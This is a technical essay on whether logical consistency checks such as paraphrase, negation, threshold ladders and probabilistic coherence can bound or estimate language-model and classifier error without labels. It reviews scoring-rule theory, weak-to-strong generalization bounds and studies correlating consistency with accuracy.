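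The first model's errors all depend on the wording, so paraphrase checks detect them easily. The last model gives the same wrong answer however the evaluator phrases the question, so it passes every check.

The variance cannot be negative, so a disagreement rate d implies that e(1 − e) is at least d/2. For d = 10%, the error rate must lie between 5.3% and 94.7%, which is barely tighter than the 5% to 95% from the simple count.

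The formula also shows that the error rate can rise while the disagreement rate falls. If a model is wrong on 60% of a question's wordings, its answers to two random wordings disagree 48% of the time. If further training makes the model always give its more common answer, the disagreement falls to zero and the error on that question rises to 100%. The same change would remove the error on a question where the model was wrong for only 20% of the wordings, because its more common answer was already correct.

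### Ladders of thresholds

In a monotonicity check, the answers to several questions can depend on each other. Suppose a model is asked four separate questions about whether a city will get more than 10, 20, 30, and 40 days of snow next winter, and it answers no, yes, no, and yes. The no for 10 contradicts the yes for 20, and the no for 30 contradicts the yes for 40. These contradictions have no answer in common, so the model has made at least two errors. Changing both noes to yes would make the answers consistent, so we cannot prove more than two errors from logic alone.

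Only five sets of answers to the four questions can be true, from four noes to four yeses, and the model's answers differ from each in two or three places. In this case, the check shows that the model made at least two errors and at most three. A model that answers no to all four questions passes the check, but it has made four errors if it snows on 50 days.

The number of contradictions among a model's answers can exceed the minimum number of errors needed to explain them. The answers no, yes, no, yes break the required relation in three of the six pairs formed by the four questions. The answers no, yes, yes, yes also break it in three, because the first no contradicts each later yes, but changing that no removes all three contradictions. To avoid overstating the minimum, an evaluator can either find the smallest set of changes that removes every contradiction or count only contradictions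 that share no answers.

### Probabilities

Probability forecasts have to be scored by squared error instead of a count of errors, because a forecast of 0.6 is not simply right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event A and 0.6 to its negation. If A happens, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. If A does not happen, the two errors swap and the total is the same. The closest pair of forecasts that adds up to one is 0.5 and 0.5, which has a total squared error of 0.50 either way. Replacing the model's forecasts with this pair therefore lowers the total by 0.02, and the evaluator knows this before the outcome.

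Every negation pair works like this. Let g be the gap f(A) + f(not A) − 1. The closest consistent pair subtracts g/2 from both forecasts. Call the corrected probability of A m, and let y be 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. Then

mean squared error of the two forecasts = g²/4 + (m − y)²

For the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The evaluator can calculate the first term immediately but must wait for the outcome to calculate the second. If every forecast is 0 or 1, averaging the formula over many pairs gives v/2 + c again.

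The first term is usually small because it depends on the square of the gap. A gap of 0.1 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. Before Yuan and colleagues corrected their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its squared negation gap averaged 0.047, so these contradictions accounted for about 0.012 of its mean squared error over questions and their negations. Its Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, so a negation check could not detect most of its error.

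The guaranteed saving also holds for penalties other than squared error and for logical relations other than negation. Bruno de Finetti first studied it for squared error, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to all continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Absolute error is not proper, because her expected penalty falls from 0.48 to 0.47 when she says 0.65.

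Predd and colleagues call a set of forecasts coherent if a single assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual rules could produce all of them. They proved that every incoherent set has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. In their example, event E implies event F, but a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. Changing the forecasts to 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F lowers the total squared error in all three possible cases: from 0.205 to 0.17 if both events happen, from 1.105 to 0.37 if only F happens, and from 1.205 to 1.17 if neither does.

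The proof is geometric. A set of forecasts for n events is a point with n coordinates, and each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points, and they fill a region with no dents or holes. An incoherent forecast lies outside this region. Moving it to the nearest point of the region, with distance measured in a way that matches the scoring rule, brings it closer to every point inside, including the outcome that occurs. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows that this lowers the penalty by at least the distance moved. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) extends the theorem to more penalties by replacing the continuity requirement with a weaker condition, and proves that this condition cannot be weakened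 further.

The arbitrage metric of Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues equals this guaranteed saving when the penalty is logarithmic, because the trader's profit on each event is the drop in penalty from replacing the old price with the new one. A score of 0.01 therefore means that the trader's new prices would have had a total penalty at least 0.01 lower than the old prices, however the events turned out.

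The theorem also states that no coherent set of forecasts is worse than another set in every possible outcome, which limits its use for ranking models. Suppose one model gives A and not A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The second does better if A happens and worse if it does not, so we cannot tell from logic alone which is the better forecaster.

The guarantee also applies only to the total error across the related questions, while forecasting benchmarks usually score the original question alone. If forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not A are both changed to 0.5 and A happens, the squared error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total still falls, because the error on not A drops from 0.36 to 0.25. In a similar example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at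 least five, which can't both be right. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it worse. The two numbers alone don't show which one needed to change, so Yuan and colleagues looked for that information in the reasoning behind each forecast.

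### From a lower bound to an estimate

To estimate the error rate from v/2 + c, an evaluator needs an assumption about c. One option is to assume that errors on the two versions are independent and equally likely on every question, so that c = e². Then v = 2e(1 − e), which has two solutions for e. For model A, whose violation rate is 10%, they are 5.3% and 94.7%, and the evaluator must also assume that the model is usually right to choose the first. Model A's true error rate was 10%. For model B, the same method gives 2.0%, but the true error rate was 14%. Both estimates are too low because a model that gets one version of a question wrong is more likely than average to get the other version wrong too.

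Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, built a more elaborate estimator, which combines logical contradictions with agreement among several classifiers. They tested it on data from a project that sorts noun phrases into categories such as city and animal. Six classifiers judged about 554,000 phrases. For each classifier and category the method estimates an error rate, and for each phrase it also estimates the true category, using rules of the following kinds:

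- If a classifier is not making an error, its answer matches the truth, and if it is making an error, its answer is the opposite of the truth.
- If a phrase is really an animal and a classifier calls it a city, that classifier is making an error, because nothing is both.
- If a phrase is really a cat and a classifier denies that it is an animal, that classifier is making an error, because every cat is an animal.

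The true categories and the error rates are unknown, so the method treats each statement as true to some degree between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier gives "city" a value of 0.9 for some phrase, and the current estimate that the phrase is an animal is 0.8. The second rule is satisfied only if the city classifier's error rate is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the current estimate of that error rate is 0.2, the rule falls short by 0.5. The program adjusts all the unknown values together to minimize the weighted total of these shortfalls. Many contradictions push up a classifier's estimated error rate, but a single one has little effect because the same rate has to fit the classifier's answers on all the other phrases.

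Platanios and colleagues compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. They report that their estimates were off by a total of 0.152 per category on seven mutually exclusive categories, and by 0.180 on a larger set that also included relations such as cats being animals. The best competing methods were off by 0.229 and 0.291. The paper's definition implies that these totals are sums over the six classifiers, so a typical estimate would be off by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points. The method also performed well on other data without logical constraints, where it relied on agreement alone.

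The estimator has the same problem of two possible solutions. If someone replaced every error rate with one minus that rate and reversed every true answer, the rules of the first kind would fit the data exactly as well. Logical constraints can sometimes rule out the reversed solution. For example, a phrase that belongs to one of seven exclusive categories would, after the reversal, belong to the other six at once. Negation and paraphrase checks can't do this, because a model that is wrong about everything still gives opposite answers to opposite questions and the same answer to equivalent ones. In such cases Platanios and colleagues assume that most of the classifiers are right more than half the time, and add this as a rule with a small weight.

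That assumption is reasonable for classifiers that examine different features of a phrase and therefore tend to make different mistakes. But the rules amount to a weighted majority vote, so if five of the six classifiers share a mistake, the method is likely to attribute the error to the sixth. Several versions of a student trained on the same weak labels could easily share mistakes.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, asks what an evaluator can conclude without assuming anything about how good the classifiers are. If two classifiers disagree on any item of a test, they cannot both have a perfect score. If they agree on every item, they must have the same score, but it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

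Disagreement can still show that a judge is too inaccurate. Suppose two judges grade 100 programs as acceptable or not and differ on 30. Between them they have made at least 30 errors, so at least one has made 15 or more. If both judges must be at least 90% accurate, at least one has failed, though the disagreements don't show which. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that even the number of times a judge gives each verdict can rule out some scores. In one example, a panel compares 25 pairs of chatbot replies and prefers the first reply five times. If the correct answer key prefers the first reply eight times, the panel got at most five of those eight right.

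He compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which signal a problem without locating its cause, and notes that they can never detect experts who agree on a wrong answer. An alarm can also go off because the test has no correct answer key. Human experts who compared chatbot replies for a widely used benchmark agreed about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of items, they cannot both be more than 90% accurate, and for some items neither reply may really have been better. All the lower bounds above assume that the questions have true answers.

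### Adding imperfect labels

An engineer with a weak supervisor can compare the student's answers with weak labels as well as check them for consistency. Under certain conditions, agreement with the labels and the violation rate together put an upper limit on the student's error, though neither measures accuracy on its own.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, for a classifier trained on labels from an earlier, imperfect classifier. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image, can make them identical. Their proof assumes separation, meaning that these changes almost never alter the true answer, so almost all the consistency checks are sound. It also assumes expansion, meaning that the neighbours of any small set of inputs in one class make up a share of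 that class at least k times as large as the set's own share.

Let s be the supervisor's error rate, D the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and R the share of inputs for which some small change alters the student's answer. If the supervisor mislabels less than a third of each class and k is greater than 3, then

student's error rate ≤ [(k + 1)/(k − 1)] × D + [2k/(k − 1)] × R − s

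Suppose the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time and k is 5. The limit on the student's error rate is then 1.5D + 2.5R − 10%. A student that disagrees with the weak labels on 10% of inputs and never contradicts itself has an error rate of at most 5%, half its supervisor's. If it contradicts itself on 4% of inputs, the limit rises to 15% and no longer guarantees that the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

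If a student copies its supervisor exactly, D is zero and the student's error rate is 10%, so the inequality can hold only if R is at least 8%. Therefore, when expansion holds, a student cannot copy its supervisor's errors without contradicting itself.

The reason is that the supervisor's mistakes have many correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose all the inputs belong to one class and the student repeats the supervisor's mistake on 4% of them. With k = 5, the neighbours of these inputs make up at least 20% of all inputs. The supervisor mislabels only 10% of inputs, so at least 10% are neighbours with correct labels. A student with no consistency violations must give these neighbours the same wrong answer, so it disagrees with their labels. It also disagrees with the labels of the 6% of inputs on which it has corrected the supervisor, which brings the total to at least 16%. A student that corrected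 every mistake would disagree on only 10%, so it would fit the weak labels better.

In this example, if every check is sound, training that minimizes the weighted sum of D and R produces a student with an error rate of at most 5%. If 1% of inputs have a small change that alters the true answer, the limit rises to 7.5%. Since s and k are the same for all students of one supervisor, an engineer could in principle rank the students by 1.5D + 2.5R. That would rank them by the limits on their error rates rather than by the error rates themselves, and the engineer would need to know k to choose the weights.

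Wei and colleagues also consider training without any labels, where the student only has to be consistent and use every class often enough. Under a broader expansion assumption, it can learn to sort inputs into the right groups, but it can't learn which label belongs to which group. For yes-or-no questions, it would still need outside evidence to determine which group is "yes" and which is "no".

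Expansion is a demanding assumption for logical consistency checks. If a question's only neighbours are its paraphrases, the set of all its wordings has no neighbours outside itself, and k is 1. A supervisor that gets the question wrong in every wording can then pass its mistake to the student without causing any violations. Expansion requires each group of mislabelled questions to be linked to questions that the supervisor labels correctly. Wei and colleagues found such links among computer-generated images, where small alterations connected misclassified images to correctly classified ones.

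*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) adapted the theory to students that learn from weaker supervisors and used paraphrases as neighbours. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a language model's numerical representation of the text. A student that saw only word counts could have copied the rule by giving weight to just those two words, but it would then have changed its verdict whenever a paraphrase swapped one of them for a synonym. The rule's mistakes depend on wording, so in this case paraphrases do connect them to correctly labelled reviews.

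For a given set of correctly labelled reviews, Lang and colleagues measured expansion as the share of all mislabelled reviews that neighbour the set, divided by the share of all correctly labelled reviews that the set contains. Expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. On the negative reviews, the rule that supervised the student was wrong 11% of the time. Their theory limited the student's error to 5%, and its worst error in five training runs was 4%. On the positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, the limit was 37%, and the student's worst error was 35%. The theory therefore guaranteed that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews but not for positive ones, and the results agreed, though this is one small experiment with a very simple supervisor.

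In Wei and colleagues' result, R counts an input if any allowed change alters the student's answer. An evaluator who tries only a few paraphrases could miss one that does, so the measured violation rate can be lower than R. Lang and colleagues also proved a version for students that, on most inputs, give the same answer as on most of the input's neighbours. This version needs a stronger form of expansion and gives a looser limit. If the student's answers differ between random neighbours 2% of the time on average, up to 20% of inputs could still get a different answer from more than a tenth of their neighbours.

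Lang and colleagues needed the true labels to measure expansion, because they had to know which reviews the rule had mislabelled. Even with the labels, finding the set that expands least is not practical, so they trained students on many different samples and kept the lowest value they found. The true minimum may be lower. An engineer without ground truth can measure how often a student disagrees with the weak labels and estimate how often it contradicts itself, but would have to assume a value for the expansion of the supervisor's mistakes.

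## Correlations between violations and accuracy across different models

The more consistent of two models is not necessarily the more accurate one. Researchers can find out how often it is by measuring violations and accuracy for many models on tasks with known answers, then correlating the two. The results for forecasters, image classifiers and question-answering models range from an almost perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy to a reversed one, where the more consistent models were less accurate.

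### At most fourteen forecasters

Paleka and colleagues built 15 forecasters from nine 2024 language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Six of the models appear twice, once giving only a probability and once writing out their reasoning first.

Each forecaster answered questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the outcomes. Each forecaster received a Brier score on the original questions and a violation score on the checks built from them. Each check had 200 sets of related questions from the websites and 300 from the news, but o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check because it was expensive to run.

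The researchers then excluded every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B without written reasoning. The researchers said that keeping such forecasters would unfairly favour their hypothesis, presumably because a few very bad and very inconsistent forecasters can produce a high correlation by themselves. At most 14 forecasters remained.

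The table gives the correlations that Paleka and colleagues found between violation score and Brier score. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The arbitrage metric is the guaranteed betting profit described earlier, and the frequentist metric compares a gap with the error that random sampling would cause.

| Check | Arbitrage, websites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, websites | Frequentist, news |
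|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
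| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

A correlation can be converted into the chance of choosing the better of two models. Suppose an evaluator picks two forecasters at random and prefers the more consistent one. If consistency and accuracy scores are jointly normal, the preferred forecaster is the more accurate one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for a random choice. This probability is 71% for r = 0.62, 66% for r = 0.49, and 87% for the correlation of 0.92 for Cond on the website questions.

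These correlations are uncertain because there were few forecasters. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n forecasters. For r = 0.62 and n = 14, z is 0.725 and the standard error is 0.302. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.13 to 1.32, which converts back to a correlation between 0.13 and 0.87. If only ten forecasters had remained, the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.90. For the aggregate on the news questions, where r = 0.49, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.81 even with 14 forecasters.

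The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the forecasters as independent although some are the same model with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues warn that their selection of forecasters is limited and may not represent future forecasters.

The table has 40 correlations for single checks, and the highest of 40 noisy numbers is likely to be lower in a new sample. But Cond and CondCond, the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, have correlations of at least 0.69 in all four columns, so their result doesn't depend on one lucky value.

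Negation is a less reliable indicator of accuracy. Its arbitrage correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters who contradicted themselves more on negation forecast slightly better. With 14 forecasters, the interval around −0.36 runs from −0.75 to 0.21, so there may be no relationship. Ranking forecasters on the news questions by negation alone would have been no better than chance and possibly worse.

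### The choice of check and score

Hedging may be one reason for these differences. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks and fails But, Cond and CondCond, which have the highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions. A forecaster that keeps its answers near 50% does well on the other seven checks whether or not it knows anything, so its score on them reflects both knowledge and caution.

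Results for two forecasters tested on news questions fit this explanation. Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of its time, and they used GPT-4o-mini as the baseline of a separate experiment. o1-mini failed more often than GPT-4o-mini on all seven checks that a constant 50% forecast passes, including Negation (52% against 43%), Paraphrase (53% against 27%) and Or (48% against 13%). It failed less often on the other three: But (63% against 75%), Cond (66% against 88%) and CondCond (54% against 85%). The average violation over all ten checks was 0.06 for o1-mini and 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini did better on the aggregate score but worse on CondCond.

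This comparison covers only two models, and the researchers didn't test the hedging explanation. That explanation also fits the website questions less well, because the arbitrage correlation for the But check was only 0.20 there.

The correlation for the But check on those same questions was 0.67 with the frequentist metric. For ExpEvidence, it was 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the frequentist metric. Both metrics were applied to the same forecasters' answers, and only the formula differed. The arbitrage metric may give lower correlations because a few overconfident contradictions can dominate its average.

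The scoring formula was just as important for image classifiers, models that assign a photograph to a category. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) studied 150 of them. Its consistency check compares the category a classifier chooses for a photograph with the one it chooses after the photograph is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or has its colour removed. If the categories differ, the classifier scores 0. If they match, it scores √(p × p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities it gives that category for the two images. A classifier that is 90% sure of "dog" for the original and 40% sure for the rotated copy scores 0.6. The average of these scores is called effective invariance.

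They compared this score with accuracy on eight test sets, including the standard one for these classifiers and others of sketches, artistic renditions or blurred photographs. They first rescaled accuracy to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. The correlation was above 0.915 on every set for rotation and above 0.840 for removing colour. With 150 classifiers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.84 is only 0.79 to 0.88. They suggest using the score to choose between models when no labels are available.

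Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. A classifier that is unsure about both images spreads its probability thinly over many categories for each, so the two lists are nearly the same and the divergence is small even if the classifier's top choice changes. Since a larger divergence means less consistency, a useful divergence score should have a strongly negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.861 on the standard test set, but −0.173, 0.131 and −0.297 on three other sets. Effective invariance had a correlation with accuracy of 0.91 or above on all four.

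Effective invariance therefore depends on a classifier's confidence as well as on how often it contradicts itself. For a classifier that never changes its choice of category, the score is roughly its average confidence, and confident classifiers may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to consistency. A violation rate that only counts changed answers could correlate more weakly with accuracy than Deng and colleagues found for effective invariance.

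### Bad models that never contradict themselves

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea et al., 2025) tested 34 language models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and on five paraphrases of each question. Accuracy dropped significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable.

The accuracy scores also suggest that some of the least accurate models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Each question had four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Six models at the bottom of the list all scored 22% on one benchmark, 25% on the next and 23% on the third, and their scores on the other three were almost identical. Models from different developers would get matching scores like these if they all chose the same option number for every question. Because the researchers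 kept the options in their original order, such a model would never violate the check, even though it is only about as accurate as guessing.

The formula for paraphrase disagreement in the previous section gives a similar prediction for models that do read the question. If a model's errors depend entirely on the wording, it answers exactly one of two random wordings correctly with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate.

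| Error rate | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 18% |

Disagreement increases with the error rate up to 50% and then decreases. Models with more disagreement therefore make more errors among models that are usually right, but fewer among models that are usually wrong. A group with both kinds of model could show almost no correlation even though the error rate exactly determines disagreement. This relationship treats each answer only as right or wrong, so it doesn't fully describe a four-option test, where two wrong answers can also differ from each other.

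The correlation therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the choice of models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several from the Qwen 3 family, on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy on the original wording ranged from 0% to 38% on SimpleQA, which contains hard factual questions, and from 63% to 95% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. If errors depended on wording alone, better models would be more consistent on GSM8K and less consistent on SimpleQA.

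Faghih and colleagues found that rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case, 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. The changes largely cancel out in the average because some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore have quite different violation rates.

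Unlike the checks in earlier sections, their method requires ground truth for the factual questions, because they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted and then compared the grades. A model that gives five different wrong answers to five paraphrases counts as consistent, since all five are graded incorrect. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 0% on SimpleQA, so its grades could differ only when it attempted some wordings of a question and declined others.

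### Questions with popular wrong answers

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* that consistency and accuracy are independent. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which many people hold a false belief, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds (nothing happens).

They rephrased each question in four ways, for example by using synonyms or changing the sentence structure. A classifier then judged how often the answers meant the same thing. They measured accuracy by comparing the model's answers with reference answers using ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two texts are.

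The published correlation coefficients come from the answers of a single model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They therefore describe whether this model is more accurate on the questions it answers consistently, not whether more consistent models are more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and the measure of how widely the model's answers vary in meaning was 0.11 when accuracy was scored with ROUGE and 0.44 with BLEURT, so the conclusion that the two are independent depends partly on the accuracy measure.

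The researchers also published averages for eight models, which allow a comparison across models:

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy (ROUGE) | Accuracy (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.1 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| OPT-350M | 2.1 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 22.4 | 36.7 | 44.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 24.4 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 | 27.9 | 38.0 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20.7 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
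| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 43.9 |

Across these eight models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is −0.47 with ROUGE (95% interval −0.88 to 0.35) and −0.77 with BLEURT (−0.96 to −0.14). The intervals are wide because there are so few models. Neither result supports choosing the more consistent model on this benchmark.

The four OPT models, which Meta trained at different sizes, suggest a reason. The two larger ones were far more consistent than the two smaller ones but scored lower on both accuracy measures. TruthfulQA also found that larger models were often less truthful on its questions. A larger model has learned more of what people commonly write, including their misconceptions. If it has learned that swallowing watermelon seeds is harmful, it will probably say so however the evaluator phrases the question. A small model that has learned neither the misconception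 nor the truth gives vague or varying answers, so it repeats the false belief less often. In such cases, greater ability makes a model more consistent but less accurate.

Raj and colleagues also compared the consistency of all answers with that of the accurate answers alone. For OPT-6.7B, consistency fell from 24.4 to 19.7 when they counted only accurate answers, so its inaccurate answers were more consistent than its accurate ones. For text-davinci-003, consistency rose from 53.9 to 60.4.

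The accuracy scores are questionable. OPT-125M has the same ROUGE score as Llama 2-13B, a model a hundred times its size. The two accuracy measures are supposed to measure the same thing, but their correlation for text-davinci-003 was only 0.41. Some of the negative correlation could come from scores rewarding answers that merely resemble the reference text. The study is therefore weak evidence that consistency and accuracy are unrelated in general, but it shows that the positive correlation among forecasters need not appear on other tasks.

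### General ability as a common cause

Where models with fewer violations are also more accurate, general ability could explain the correlation by reducing both errors and contradictions. The evaluator would then learn little from the violation rate that they couldn't learn from the model's size or its scores on standard tests.

Chess engines show this effect most clearly, because researchers can change an engine's strength and keep everything else the same. Leela Chess Zero evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations, and researchers can set how much it searches. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, to 3,200 steps, consistency failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the search removed 31% to 47% of the remaining failures.

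They conclude that when engines have different designs, the stronger one isn't necessarily more consistent. But they base this on only Leela and two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by chess experts. They also warn that a given difference in Stockfish's evaluation doesn't mean the same as an equal difference in Leela's. The evidence for this conclusion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that more search makes a single engine more consistent.

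Among language models, GPT-4 had fewer strong violations than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting checks. The rate fell from 30.8% to 12.5% on paraphrase and from 42.0% to 16.0% on monotonicity, in addition to the reductions on negation and Bayes' rule given earlier. Most of the questions were about events years away, so the researchers had no accuracy figures to compare with these rates. GPT-4's rate was about 80% lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's on negation but only about 14% lower on Bayes' rule, so the apparent size of an improvement in ability depends on the check.

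Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation they found between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on the college-level questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the aggregate arbitrage metric. At these correlations, MMLU would identify the better of two forecasters 69% and 62% of the time, and the arbitrage metric 71% and 66%. With at most 14 forecasters, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The frequentist metric had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

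We can estimate how much of the correlation would remain among forecasters with equal MMLU scores. The partial correlation, which holds a third quantity fixed, is

(r_VB − r_VM × r_MB) / √[(1 − r_VM²)(1 − r_MB²)]

V is the violation score, B the Brier score and M the error rate on MMLU. For the website questions, the published figures give r_VB = 0.62 and r_MB = 0.55, but not r_VM. Whatever the value of r_VM, the partial correlation between V and B, controlling for M, is at least 0.34 for the website questions and 0.33 for the news questions. So MMLU scores can't account for the whole correlation between V and B in this sample. But with 14 forecasters, the 95% interval around 0.34 runs from −0.26 to 0.75, so the remainder could still be due to chance.

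MMLU is also an imperfect measure of ability, so controlling for it removes only part of ability's effect. The researchers had to use the closest available MMLU result for each forecaster, and a model may forecast better when it reasons in writing. The Brier score also depends partly on how recent a model's training data is, so a capable model with older data may forecast worse than a weaker one with newer data. This could instead hide part of a real link between consistency and skill.

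Psychologists have studied the same question in people. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked poker novices, occasional players and experts to judge probabilities in poker and in an equivalent urn task. Coherence, meaning agreement with the rules of probability, correlated with accuracy both across the three groups and across individuals. Earlier studies had often found no correlation. Zhu and colleagues reproduced both kinds of result with a model in which people estimate probabilities from samples.

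The simulating forecaster behind the frequentist metric is a simple version of such a model, and it shows how the number of simulated futures can affect both accuracy and consistency violations. It simulates n futures for an event and another n for its negation, so if the true probability is p, each forecast has an average squared sampling error of p(1 − p)/n. The two errors are independent, so the average squared gap between the sum of the forecasts and 1 is twice as large, 2p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.5, going from 10 simulated futures to 100 reduces the average squared error from 0.025 to 0.0025 and the average squared gap from 0.05 to 0.005.

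Now suppose that the forecaster imagines the wrong futures, so that the event happens in 70% of them when its true probability is 50%. With more samples, its forecasts for the event and its negation approach 0.7 and 0.3, so the gap between their sum and one shrinks to zero, but the squared error of each forecast approaches 0.04. Contradictions should therefore follow accuracy closely among forecasters who differ mainly in how noisy they are, but the two may be unrelated among those who differ mainly in how mistaken their picture of the world is.

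### Models of similar ability

When the models in a group are close in ability, the correlation usually falls. Suppose violations and accuracy follow the same straight line in a broad group and in a narrower one, with the same scatter around the line. If accuracy varies only u times as much in the narrower group, the correlation becomes

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For u = 0.2, the correlation of 0.92 that Paleka and colleagues found for Cond falls to 0.42, and the chance of choosing the better of two models falls from 87% to 64%. Their aggregate correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.16, and the chance of choosing the better model falls from 71% to 55%.

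Some of the image classifiers seem to behave like this. Deng and colleagues ran their comparison on two very hard test sets, one of blurred photographs and one of photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. On these sets, 83 of the classifiers had an accuracy below 20%. The overall correlation was still about 0.88 or higher, but most of the classifiers trained only on the standard data were scattered at low accuracy. The linear trend came mainly from classifiers trained on much more data, which were both more accurate and more consistent.

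Violation rates can correlate with accuracy only if models also differ in consistency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, tests the consistency of language models' forecasts on nested chains, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000, and on sets of outcomes of which exactly one can happen. Most of the models did extremely well on both. If nearly every model passes nearly every check, the violation rate can't distinguish between them, however much they differ in accuracy.

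These checks may have been easier to pass than the tests by Paleka and colleagues, who asked each question separately. Here the outcomes belong to a single event, and a model that sees them listed together can easily put them in order. Yuan and colleagues still found logical inconsistency in a GPT-5.1 forecaster in 2026, so newer models aren't consistent on every kind of check.

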